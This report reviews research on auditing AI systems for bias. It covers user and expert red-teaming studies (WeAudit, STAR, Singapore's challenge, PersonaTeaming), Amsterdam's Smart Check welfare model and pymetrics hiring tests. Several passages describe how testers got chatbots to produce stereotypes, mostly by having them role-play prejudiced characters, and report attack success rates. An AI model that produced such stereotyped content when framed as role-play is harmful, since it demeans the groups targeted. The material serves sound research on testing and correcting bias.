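| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
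| Successful attempts, all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Kinds of attack each student tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Kinds of failure each student looked for | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The students themselves judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and the AI may have influenced them. When it flagged a failure, they recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports unchanged. The AI flagged 89% of the exchanges it checked, and one student complained that it "wanted to over report". Some of the improvement may therefore come from students accepting more replies as failures. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

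The suggestions helped students who had no ideas of their own, but six said seeing them had narrowed their thinking. Even without help, the students as a group tried every kind of attack. AI therefore broadened what each student tried more than what the whole group covered. Since the success rates combine all eight kinds of failure, they don't show how much the help improved the search for bias in particular.

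### What practitioners say about user audits

In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) relied mainly on interviews with 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI systems for harmful behaviour. The interviewees had agreed to discuss a sensitive subject, so they may be more committed to this kind of testing than most of their colleagues.

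All the teams had trouble recruiting testers. Half relied heavily on personal contacts or existing relationships with users. One US company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries were offensive. Another team tried to work out which combinations of attributes mattered and was overwhelmed by the number of categories. These difficulties matter because, according to the detection formula, the ten testers who could recognise a fault are more likely to find it than 100 others, but they may be much harder to reach.

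All 12 paid their testers, which is simple when each person completes a fixed task but harder when people explore freely. Paying per report leaves unsuccessful attempts unpaid, and the students who used WeAudit tried about five sets of prompts for every report. Paying by the hour could reward people who only pretend to work. One company considered paying extra for good feedback but could not agree on what "good" meant.

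Half of the participants worried about publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst output and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Its managers also feared that competitors would learn about the model's weaknesses. These concerns are likely to be stronger before release, when a leak could reveal the product. A company can reduce the risk by inviting only people it trusts, but this makes it even more dependent on its existing contacts.

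Findings did not always lead to changes. All 12 participants said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues, but user audits mostly produce written accounts. When a developer asked one participant what percentage of users disliked a product's recommendations, the participant had only "a complex story", which a product manager called distracting. Eight participants said companies give some users' complaints more weight than others'. One expected a complaint from a leading research institute to take priority over the same complaint from a community college student.

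Developers also need to know whether a fix has worked. Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI for online shops, and one wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. This requires the audit to save the whole conversation, not just a description of the harm.

### Released products and unreleased ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that were already public. Twitter's users and competition entrants examined a tool that millions of people had used, and Perspective and Stable Diffusion were also in general use. Park and colleagues' shopping assistant had no customers, but it existed only for research. The clearest example of testing before release comes from one of the 12 practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed. That practitioner's team let users try an unreleased chatbot and report problems. The interviews don't include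 figures for how many problems the users found or missed.

After release, far more people use a system, with their own pictures and purposes. If one person in 10,000 would notice a fault, a test with 100 people has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a million users will almost certainly find it. Users of a public product can also put pressure on its maker, whereas a developer can ignore a report from a private test without anyone outside knowing. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) studied 17,984 tweets from four cases, including Twitter's cropping tool. Some tweets proposed explanations or supplied evidence, but those that spread the news or expressed outrage seemed especially important in getting companies to respond.

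Testing before release still lets developers fix a fault before it harms anyone, which is why Lam wants people from diverse communities to audit new systems at this stage. Developers can also make the test more realistic by asking people to bring their own photos, documents and questions. To estimate how many faults the test misses, they could plant several known ones and count how many the testers report, as Adebayo and colleagues did for explanation methods, though none of these user studies did so.

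## Whether testers' backgrounds change what is found

People who recommend recruiting testers from each affected group assume that people notice faults affecting their own group more readily than outsiders do. A tester's background could change the inputs they try, how they judge an output, or the conclusion they draw from a pattern of outputs. There is fairly good evidence that background changes judgement, but the evidence that it changes what a team finds is much weaker, because most researchers have studied diverse testers without a comparison group.

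### Which inputs people try

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched 23 people of varied backgrounds look for bias in Google's image search. For the next two weeks, 22 of them kept a diary of harmful behaviour by any online system. They submitted 160 reports, covering gender, race, age, body type, religion, class and more. They came across 74 of these cases in everyday use and found the other 86 by searching for them.

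Participants' ideas for searches often came from their own lives. A computer science student expected a search for computer scientists to show mostly men. Another participant searched for "gamer" after conversations with a partner about how few women play video games, and a third searched for a maid because of the film *The Help*. Eleven participants referred to their own identity, eleven to people they knew, and twelve to news or other media, so some of the knowledge that helps people find bias is also available to outsiders. The study had no team of similar people for comparison, so it can't show how much the participants' diversity added.

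*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a controlled comparison. Its 225 participants tried to make a language model break safety rules in 8,360 conversations. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions named a randomly chosen target group, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. The success rates of members and outsiders did not differ significantly.

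This suggests that outsiders who are told which group to target can provoke a familiar kind of bias about as well as members of that group can. It doesn't show that outsiders would have thought of that group themselves.

Assigning the targets also spread the attacks fairly evenly, whereas the students who used WeAudit concentrated on race and gender. Assigned targets revealed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference. Clear instructions can therefore partly replace a diverse team, but only for groups the developer has thought to list.

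A developer could directly test whether diverse teams find more bias by planting faults in a system, giving a diverse team and a uniform team the same instructions and time, and counting the faults each team finds. None of these researchers ran such a test, so the claim that diverse teams find more bias remains plausible but unproven.

### How people judge the same output

Weidinger and colleagues found a clearer difference when people rated the finished conversations. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of their ratings, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most conversations had only group members or only outsiders as raters, so the two sets of ratings partly concern different conversations.

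The raters also seemed to object to different things. Members of the targeted group more often flagged indirect references and stereotypes that appear flattering, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A panel of only targeted-group members could therefore also miss some faults.

Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,179 people in the United States for *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*. Each person saw three sets of image search results that earlier researchers had identified as biased, plus a neutral set showing trees or flowers. They rated how harmful the bias in each set was on a seven-point scale. The table shows the percentage who called the results harmful, with the figure for people who belong to a marginalised group first in each cell and the figure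 for everyone else second.

| Search results | By gender | By sexual orientation | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" or "professor style", showing only men | 69% and 45% | 67% and 57% | 55% and 62% |
| "Weddings" or "romantic couples", showing only heterosexual couples | 42% and 24% | 47% and 28% | 28% and 35% |
| "Babies" or "CEO", showing only white people | 75% and 56% | 76% and 62% | 63% and 66% |

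Kingsley and colleagues then adjusted for the other characteristics they had measured. The odds of a higher rating (its probability divided by the probability of a lower one) were 1.6 to 1.9 times as high for people of marginalised genders as for men, and 1.3 to 1.8 times as high for people of marginalised sexual orientations as for heterosexual people. The odds were also about 1.3 to 1.5 times as high for people who experienced discrimination more often in daily life. The effect was similar for people with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation, so developers could recruit them to share the work.

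Race did not follow this pattern, even when the results showed only white people. Kingsley and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that growing media coverage may have made people of all races more alert to bias. Some participants also treated racial variety as enough. One judged a set of wedding pictures harmless because the couples were of different races, while noting that most were straight.

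The survey measures how harmful people consider a bias that researchers have already found, not who would find it. Higher ratings are also not necessarily more accurate. The main analysis leaves out the neutral pictures, which could have shown whether people who gave higher ratings also saw harm where there was none.

### What people conclude from a pattern

People can agree on what an output shows and still disagree about whether it is biased. In a study by DeVos and colleagues, one participant thought that if all firefighters were white men, an image search should show only white men. Another pointed out that real-world data can reflect discrimination, as arrest records do. Seven participants treated the search results as evidence about the world. One of them saw mostly women in a set of results and concluded that women dominated the field.

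Participants sometimes disagreed even about what they saw. After searching for "beautiful woman", one said every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone.

Group discussion helped to expose weak evidence. DeVos and colleagues held four workshops, each with three to five participants, to examine reports from the diaries. In one report, a search for ear piercings had shown only white women, and a participant asked whether the pictures had come from a company's advertisement. Another group discussed a YouTube user who kept receiving videos by male game developers, and wanted to know the user's gender, age and search history, and whether personalised advertising was switched on. The system's developers would need the same information to turn the report into a measured test.

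### The burden on people who are stereotyped

Testers who have experienced a stereotype may find it painful to make an AI system express it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as inferior to graduates of the capital's leading universities. After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice.

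The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to imagine a parent interviewing a candidate from a regional university and then disparaging the candidate to a friend. In the chatbot's version, the parent called the candidate shabby and lacking in confidence, details that were not in the request.

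The most common tactic, used in 37 attempts, was to have the chatbot play a prejudiced character. When this works, it shows that the chatbot can write convincing prejudice on request, which is weaker evidence of bias than an unfair decision about an applicant. To find out whether the prejudice affects decisions, a developer could test the chatbot on pairs of CVs that list the same grades and experience but universities in different regions.

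Kim and colleagues also measured participants' feelings before and after the task. They divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. A result of about 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Measure | Direction of change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | increased | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | increased | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | increased | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | decreased | 0.47 |

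Personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One said that because the chatbot was trained on so much of society's writing, it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me".

Yet 14 participants wanted more than 45 minutes, and most were willing to take part again. Some were proud of using a painful experience to protect others. Because the study had no comparison group or follow-up, it can't show whether outsiders would have found the same replies as upsetting, or how long the distress lasted.

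The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, offered full pay to anyone who stopped early, and watched for distress during the sessions. They recommend that future projects also reward testers for recording safe replies, because otherwise testers succeed only when the chatbot produces insults about their own group.

### Singapore's challenge

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to look for bias in four language models. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. The experts worked in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese, and the online challenge added Tamil. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation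 Report* (2025) describes the results.

The experts first chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. Indian participants ranked caste first, South Koreans included physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants mentioned prejudice against young people. Participants from several countries chose prejudice based on a person's home region. BBQ, a widely used set of test questions based on biases in the United States, has no category for caste or for regions within a country.

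The experts' local knowledge also helped them recognise bias in a model's replies. One Singaporean tester asked for a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which the tester recognised as racial stereotypes. Thai testers gave a model a false, insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. Thai speakers often use the idiom for someone who has become shrewd through experience.

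The testers imitated ordinary users and earned points for each biased reply that an annotator accepted. The table shows how many replies the experts flagged and what percentage the annotators accepted.

| Kind of bias | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47% of 218 | 70% of 352 |
| Region or nationality | 49% of 180 | 65% of 330 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 56% of 207 | 64% of 298 |
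| Wealth and social class | 46% of 145 | 66% of 281 |
| Specific to one country | 44% of 79 | 77% of 119 |
| All | 49% of 829 | 67% of 1,380 |

IMDA takes the difference between languages as a sign that safeguards may work less well outside English, though it warns that the testers' language skills may have contributed. The difference may also come from who judged the replies. IMDA's own staff assessed the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. If the local annotators recognised more stereotypes or had a lower threshold for harm, the acceptance rates would differ even if the models behaved the same in every language. The percentages also leave out replies that testers didn't flag, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter bias.

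Some of the successes may be false alarms. One tester insisted that a model choose the prettiest of three people, from Seoul, Jeolla and Gyeongsang, and it chose the person from Seoul. But Seoul came first in the list, and IMDA notes that models may choose the first option. Repeating the question with the order reversed would help show whether the model really favours Seoul.

The challenge hasn't yet provided a second measurement of bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the next challenge tested whether AI applications leak data.

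### When testers disagree

Developers often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, which can hide the judgement of a small group. Suppose 100 people rate a reply, and 10 of them belong to the group it describes. Eight of those 10 call it harmful, as do 18 of the other 90. That is only 26% of raters, so a majority vote would pass the reply. Separating the results by group would show that 80% of the group objected, compared with 20% of everyone else. The developer should also publish the number of raters in each group.

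A group's overall results can still hide disagreement among its members. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, members of the targeted group found a breach of the hate-speech rule in only half of their ratings, so asking one member is not enough to learn what the group thinks.

Weidinger and colleagues asked two annotators to rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their reasons. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. For attacks on a particular group, the third person also belonged to that group. The researchers kept all three ratings. Agreement between annotators was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

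The written reasons are useful because disagreements have different causes. Some of these annotators had interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule. Clearer instructions could solve that. Other disagreements are about what counts as harm. In Singapore's challenge, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as regional bias, but IMDA notes that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. Someone then has to decide what the system should do, and can at least record who objected and why.

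### Simulated testers

A language model could stand in for human testers if recruiting them is slow and the work distresses them. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PersonaTeaming* using personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Their software had GPT-4o rewrite up to 150 harmful requests from an existing collection, each from a persona's point of view. It then sent the new versions to six models, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies were unsafe.

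Some personas were experts at provoking models, and others were ordinary users. The software could also invent a persona for each request, and kept it if GPT-4o rated it at least as good a fit for the request as the previous one. The table compares the results with those of RainbowPlus, an automated method without personas. The diversity score is higher when the requests share fewer words.

| Method | Unsafe replies | Diversity |
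|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| With a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| With invented experts | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| With invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Expert personas led to more unsafe replies, but personas of ordinary users made little difference. The invented users varied the wording more, though different words don't necessarily reflect different experiences. The test covered unsafe replies of every kind, so it doesn't show how well personas find bias in particular.

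A simulated tester can draw only on the information in the model that plays it. If that model assigns the insulting meaning to the Thai idiom, the Thai user it simulates will probably do the same. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas fall far short of lived experience and can themselves be stereotypical. They didn't compare their personas with real people from the groups concerned.

Personas seem more promising as an aid to human testers. Deng and colleagues asked 11 professionals to write personas and use the requests that software generated from them. All 11 said the software suggested ideas they wouldn't have had. One wrote a persona of a product designer, and the software generated a request for a speech dismissing the needs of disabled people. The target model complied. Some participants were more willing to explore harmful material through a fictional character than as themselves.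 Using a character might also make red-teaming less painful for people from stereotyped groups, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Whether a few recruits are enough

Singapore's challenge had about six experts per country, and IMDA accepts that they may not represent a country's full range of cultures and languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which uses the challenge as an example, argues more optimistically that public red-teaming can draw on the diversity of a whole country and so ground tests in local norms.

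A good answer to the objection is that the recruits only have to find possible faults, which the developer can then measure. In the prisoners' conversation, for example, there are six ways to match three names to three crimes, so an unbiased model would produce the stereotyped match one time in six, and a single conversation proves little. The developer could request 100 conversations, changing the order of the crimes. If 50 contained the stereotyped match, instead of the 17 or so expected by chance, that would be very strong evidence of bias, even if the idea came from one unrepresentative tester.

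This answer works less well for judging whether people find something harmful. If three of six recruits object to a phrase, the true share in their community could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A random sample of 100 people would narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way. A developer could therefore use a few recruits to identify the phrase and a larger survey to estimate how many people object to it.

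Measurement also can't reveal a fault that no recruit noticed, so it matters who volunteers. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who completed their recruitment form but still had half as many men as women, and none of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative. Kim and colleagues had good reason to exclude applicants with signs of trauma, but some of those applicants may have known the most about the prejudice.

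## Amsterdam's welfare model: tested, corrected and then piloted

Amsterdam tried several of these methods on one system and then measured its bias again on real cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Before using it, the city compared the model's results across groups, made its workings readable, and asked welfare recipients for advice.

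The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials investigating a welfare applicant in Amsterdam may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit without warning, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Amsterdam hoped Smart Check would let it investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

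### A model that staff could read

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalised additive model like the one Kaur and colleagues' participants examined. In its basic form, it adds up one curve for each input:

total = starting value + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

score = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−total)]

Here x₁ to x₁₅ are the applicant's details and f₁ to f₁₅ are the curves. The second line turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Smart Check used 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

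In an invented case, the starting value is −0.3, an earlier benefit claim adds 0.4, three recent addresses add 0.3, and small savings subtract 0.1. The total of 0.3 gives a score of 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the applicant had only one recent address, which adds 0.1 instead of 0.3, the score would be 0.52 and the model would not flag it. Unlike a LIME explanation, this one is exact, because the model calculates the score from the same curves.

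The real inputs included past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that bias often comes from a model's use of sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check turned out to be biased even without it.

A caseworker could see from the readable curves that someone's addresses had raised their score, but not whether the number of addresses was a proxy for citizenship. The city found the model's bias by comparing groups instead.

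The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. Each was labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not, a judgment the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, so the labels could carry the investigators' biases. More than half of the training cases had the "worthy" label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients.

### Advice for and against the project

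The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved of the project. But in March 2022, after three meetings, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives, advised the city to stop the project.

The City of Amsterdam's overview of the project lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and the model then included year of birth. It thought too few applications were irregular to justify processing so much personal data, since only about 3% were fraudulent. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

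The city removed age and other variables in response to the first objection, and it says it took more care over personal data. But it continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said all its members had opposed the idea.

This consultation identified a questionable input before the first bias test. It also raised an objection that no bias test could answer, because a model could treat all groups equally and still intrude on too many people's privacy. It did not predict which groups the model would treat worse, which a committee could hardly have done from a list of variables.

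City officials would probably have had trouble guessing the council's view. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of it than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

### Which group the first test showed to be wronged

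In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the original model's results by citizenship. A false positive here is a flagged application that did not deserve investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
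| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The last row can be calculated from the first two. Dividing the false positive share by the selection rate gives 33.33% (17.68 ÷ 53.04) for non-Dutch applicants and about 39.6% (13.70 ÷ 34.58) for Dutch applicants.

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last. Flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes, so the city could truthfully have reported either result.

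The measures conflict because the recorded base rates differed between the groups. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of people whose applications did not deserve investigation, according to the labels. This was 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group, so 60% of the non-Dutch group and 47% of the Dutch group were labeled as deserving it. As in the invented tax example, some of that difference could come from the investigators rather than the applicants.

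Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to spread the harm of unjustified investigations evenly. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions, rather than the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

This seems a reasonable choice for a system that mostly imposes burdens. It is also practical because investigators can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. Its weakness is that it depends on how many people in each group have nothing for investigators to find, which can change with new applicants.

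By this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that abandoning the model would leave it with an unbiased process.

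### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

In an invented example, the training data contain 100 people from each group. Investigators judged 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases worth investigating. The developer can choose weights that make both groups look the same:

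| Past case | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not worth investigating | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to treat an input as a sign of risk merely because it is more common among non-Western applicants. The weighting doesn't change the inputs or anyone's label. If an investigator wrongly marked a case as suspicious, the model still trains on that label, though the label may count for less.

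The correction worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be false positives. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected when base rates differ. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot ended, the city stated in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

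The original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and the reweighting used to correct the model widened this gap. The city did not notice the change, but Lighthouse Reports later found it by asking for results broken down by whether applicants had children. The city confirmed that its own bias analysis had not included this breakdown.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The tests checked one attribute at a time, so they could not rule this out.

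The desk test therefore revealed a large bias before it could harm anyone, and confirmed that the correction had removed most of it from the test data. It missed the bias against parents only because nobody had included parents in the test. Its most serious failure was the false indication that the model would outperform caseworkers.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city began using Smart Check on new applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to August according to the city's overview. When Smart Check flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

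Bias reappeared in the opposite direction from the first test. The corrected model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and applicants with children than those without. The corrected model's last test had shown Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost level, so the shift for nationality was smaller than a comparison with the original model suggests.

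Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations mostly rose, and that the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam, however, says the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

The disagreement may be partly due to the lack of a reliable comparison between the model and the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. If that person knew the model's result, their judgement was not independent.

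### Why the results changed

The number of flags is the easiest failure to explain. A threshold of 0.56 might suit data in which more than half of the cases deserve investigation, but it is probably too low when few do. In the first test, the model correctly flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants whose applications deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of the other Dutch applicants. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 new applications deserved investigation, the model would correctly flag about 31 and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930.

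The real pilot was probably less extreme, because the training cases were people the city had already investigated, and ordinary applicants may get lower scores. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. That would not necessarily have removed the bias.

The pilot found more false positives among Dutch applicants. A change in the applicants could explain some of this bias, but the most obvious change, a rise in the share of people with nothing to find, should have had the opposite effect. In the first test, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones had nothing to find. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by this percentage. If the corrected model had equal false positive shares on similar cases, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Nearly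 all ordinary applicants in both groups have nothing to find, so the false positive share in the pilot should also have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

Some other difference must have contributed to the result, unless the result was due to chance. People who applied in the summer of 2023 may have had different housing or incomes from those who applied in 2021, and these differences may have affected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently. The city could check by comparing the 15 inputs between the two periods, separately for each group.

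Noisy labels are another possible explanation. A false positive is a flag that an investigator dismisses, so the count depends on the investigators as well as the model. If they dismissed flags on women more readily than flags on men, women would have more false positives even if the model were equally accurate for both. It may be relevant that the pilot showed bias against women and Dutch nationals, the same two groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. But experts had also checked the flags in the first test, which showed the opposite pattern, so lenient investigators can't be the whole explanation unless their habits had changed. To test this, the city could have had two investigators judge the same sample of cases without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality, or whether the model had flagged the case.

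### What 1,600 applications can settle

According to the Pulitzer Center story, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. How well a sample of this size can reveal a 22% difference depends on how common false positives were. The table shows results for three possible false positive rates, assuming 800 men and 800 women. The last column shows how many people of each sex the city would have needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

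| False positive share, men | False positive share, women | z | People needed of each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.0 | 6,800 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.4 | 3,200 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 2.1 | 1,400 |

Only the last row exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. The journalists compared eight pairs of groups, and a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons would raise the threshold to about 2.7, which no row reaches. The difference between women and men could therefore be real or due to chance.

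The city's word "inconclusive" seems right for the bias, because the pilot was too small to show either that the bias had reversed or that the model was fair. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and wanted about 12 more months of testing. If the pilot lasted three months, another year at the same pace would have added about 6,400 applications, or 3,200 of each sex, enough for the middle row of the table.

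The sample was large enough to support a clearer conclusion about the number of flags. If caseworkers would have flagged 7% of these applications, chance alone would rarely have pushed the figure above 8.3%. The pilot's most reliable finding was probably that the model flagged too many people, a problem the desk test had missed.

### What the journalists could check

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave the journalists several versions of the model and its documentation, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

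The totals covered sex, three age cutoffs, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood, each separately. The journalists could compare women with men and Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, but they could not test de Zwart's concern about migrant women. They also could not compare individual applicants' details to see whether the population had changed.

They also had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign that anyone had altered them, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce how it had originally split the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports says the results were substantively the same. The differences matter most for small gaps, such as those that remained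 after the correction.

### The decision to stop

In October 2023, an audit of the city's algorithms recommended that its executive discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is unbiased. The executive agreed in its formal reply, City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. The executive had no agreed standard when the Smart Check results came in. In early November, De Zwart formally recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

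Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, although its own test had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

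## Hiring models that passed a bias test before use

Amsterdam's pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications, too few to show whether its model's bias had really reversed. Much more data exists on hiring models from pymetrics, a company that tested each model for bias before an employer could use it. In 2020 outside auditors confirmed that the company followed its stated procedure. A later study of 4.2 million applications found large racial gaps in the models' recommendations for some jobs.

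### How pymetrics built and tested a model

Applicants played 12 short online games based on psychological experiments. One involves popping balloons and measures willingness to take risks. Software turned each person's play into features, 64 in the version the auditors examined. The models did not use applicants' names, CVs, race or sex.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company made a model for a particular job:

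1. The employer chose employees who did the job well, usually 50 to 100, and they played the games.
2. A data scientist at pymetrics drew a comparison group from the company's database of past players, to stand in for likely applicants.
3. Software looked for a model that could tell the two groups apart, so a high score meant that someone played like the employer's best staff.
4. The data scientist ran the model on a test set, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex. The company picked these people so that each group was equally large.
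5. The software calculated the lowest impact ratio, separately for race and for sex. It had to reach 0.8 at two cutoffs, the 50th percentile of scores ("recommended") and the 70th ("highly recommended").
6. If the model failed, the software tried other combinations of features. If no accurate model passed, the company asked the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or dropped the model.

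Using two cutoffs makes the test stricter, because a model can pass at one and fail at the other.

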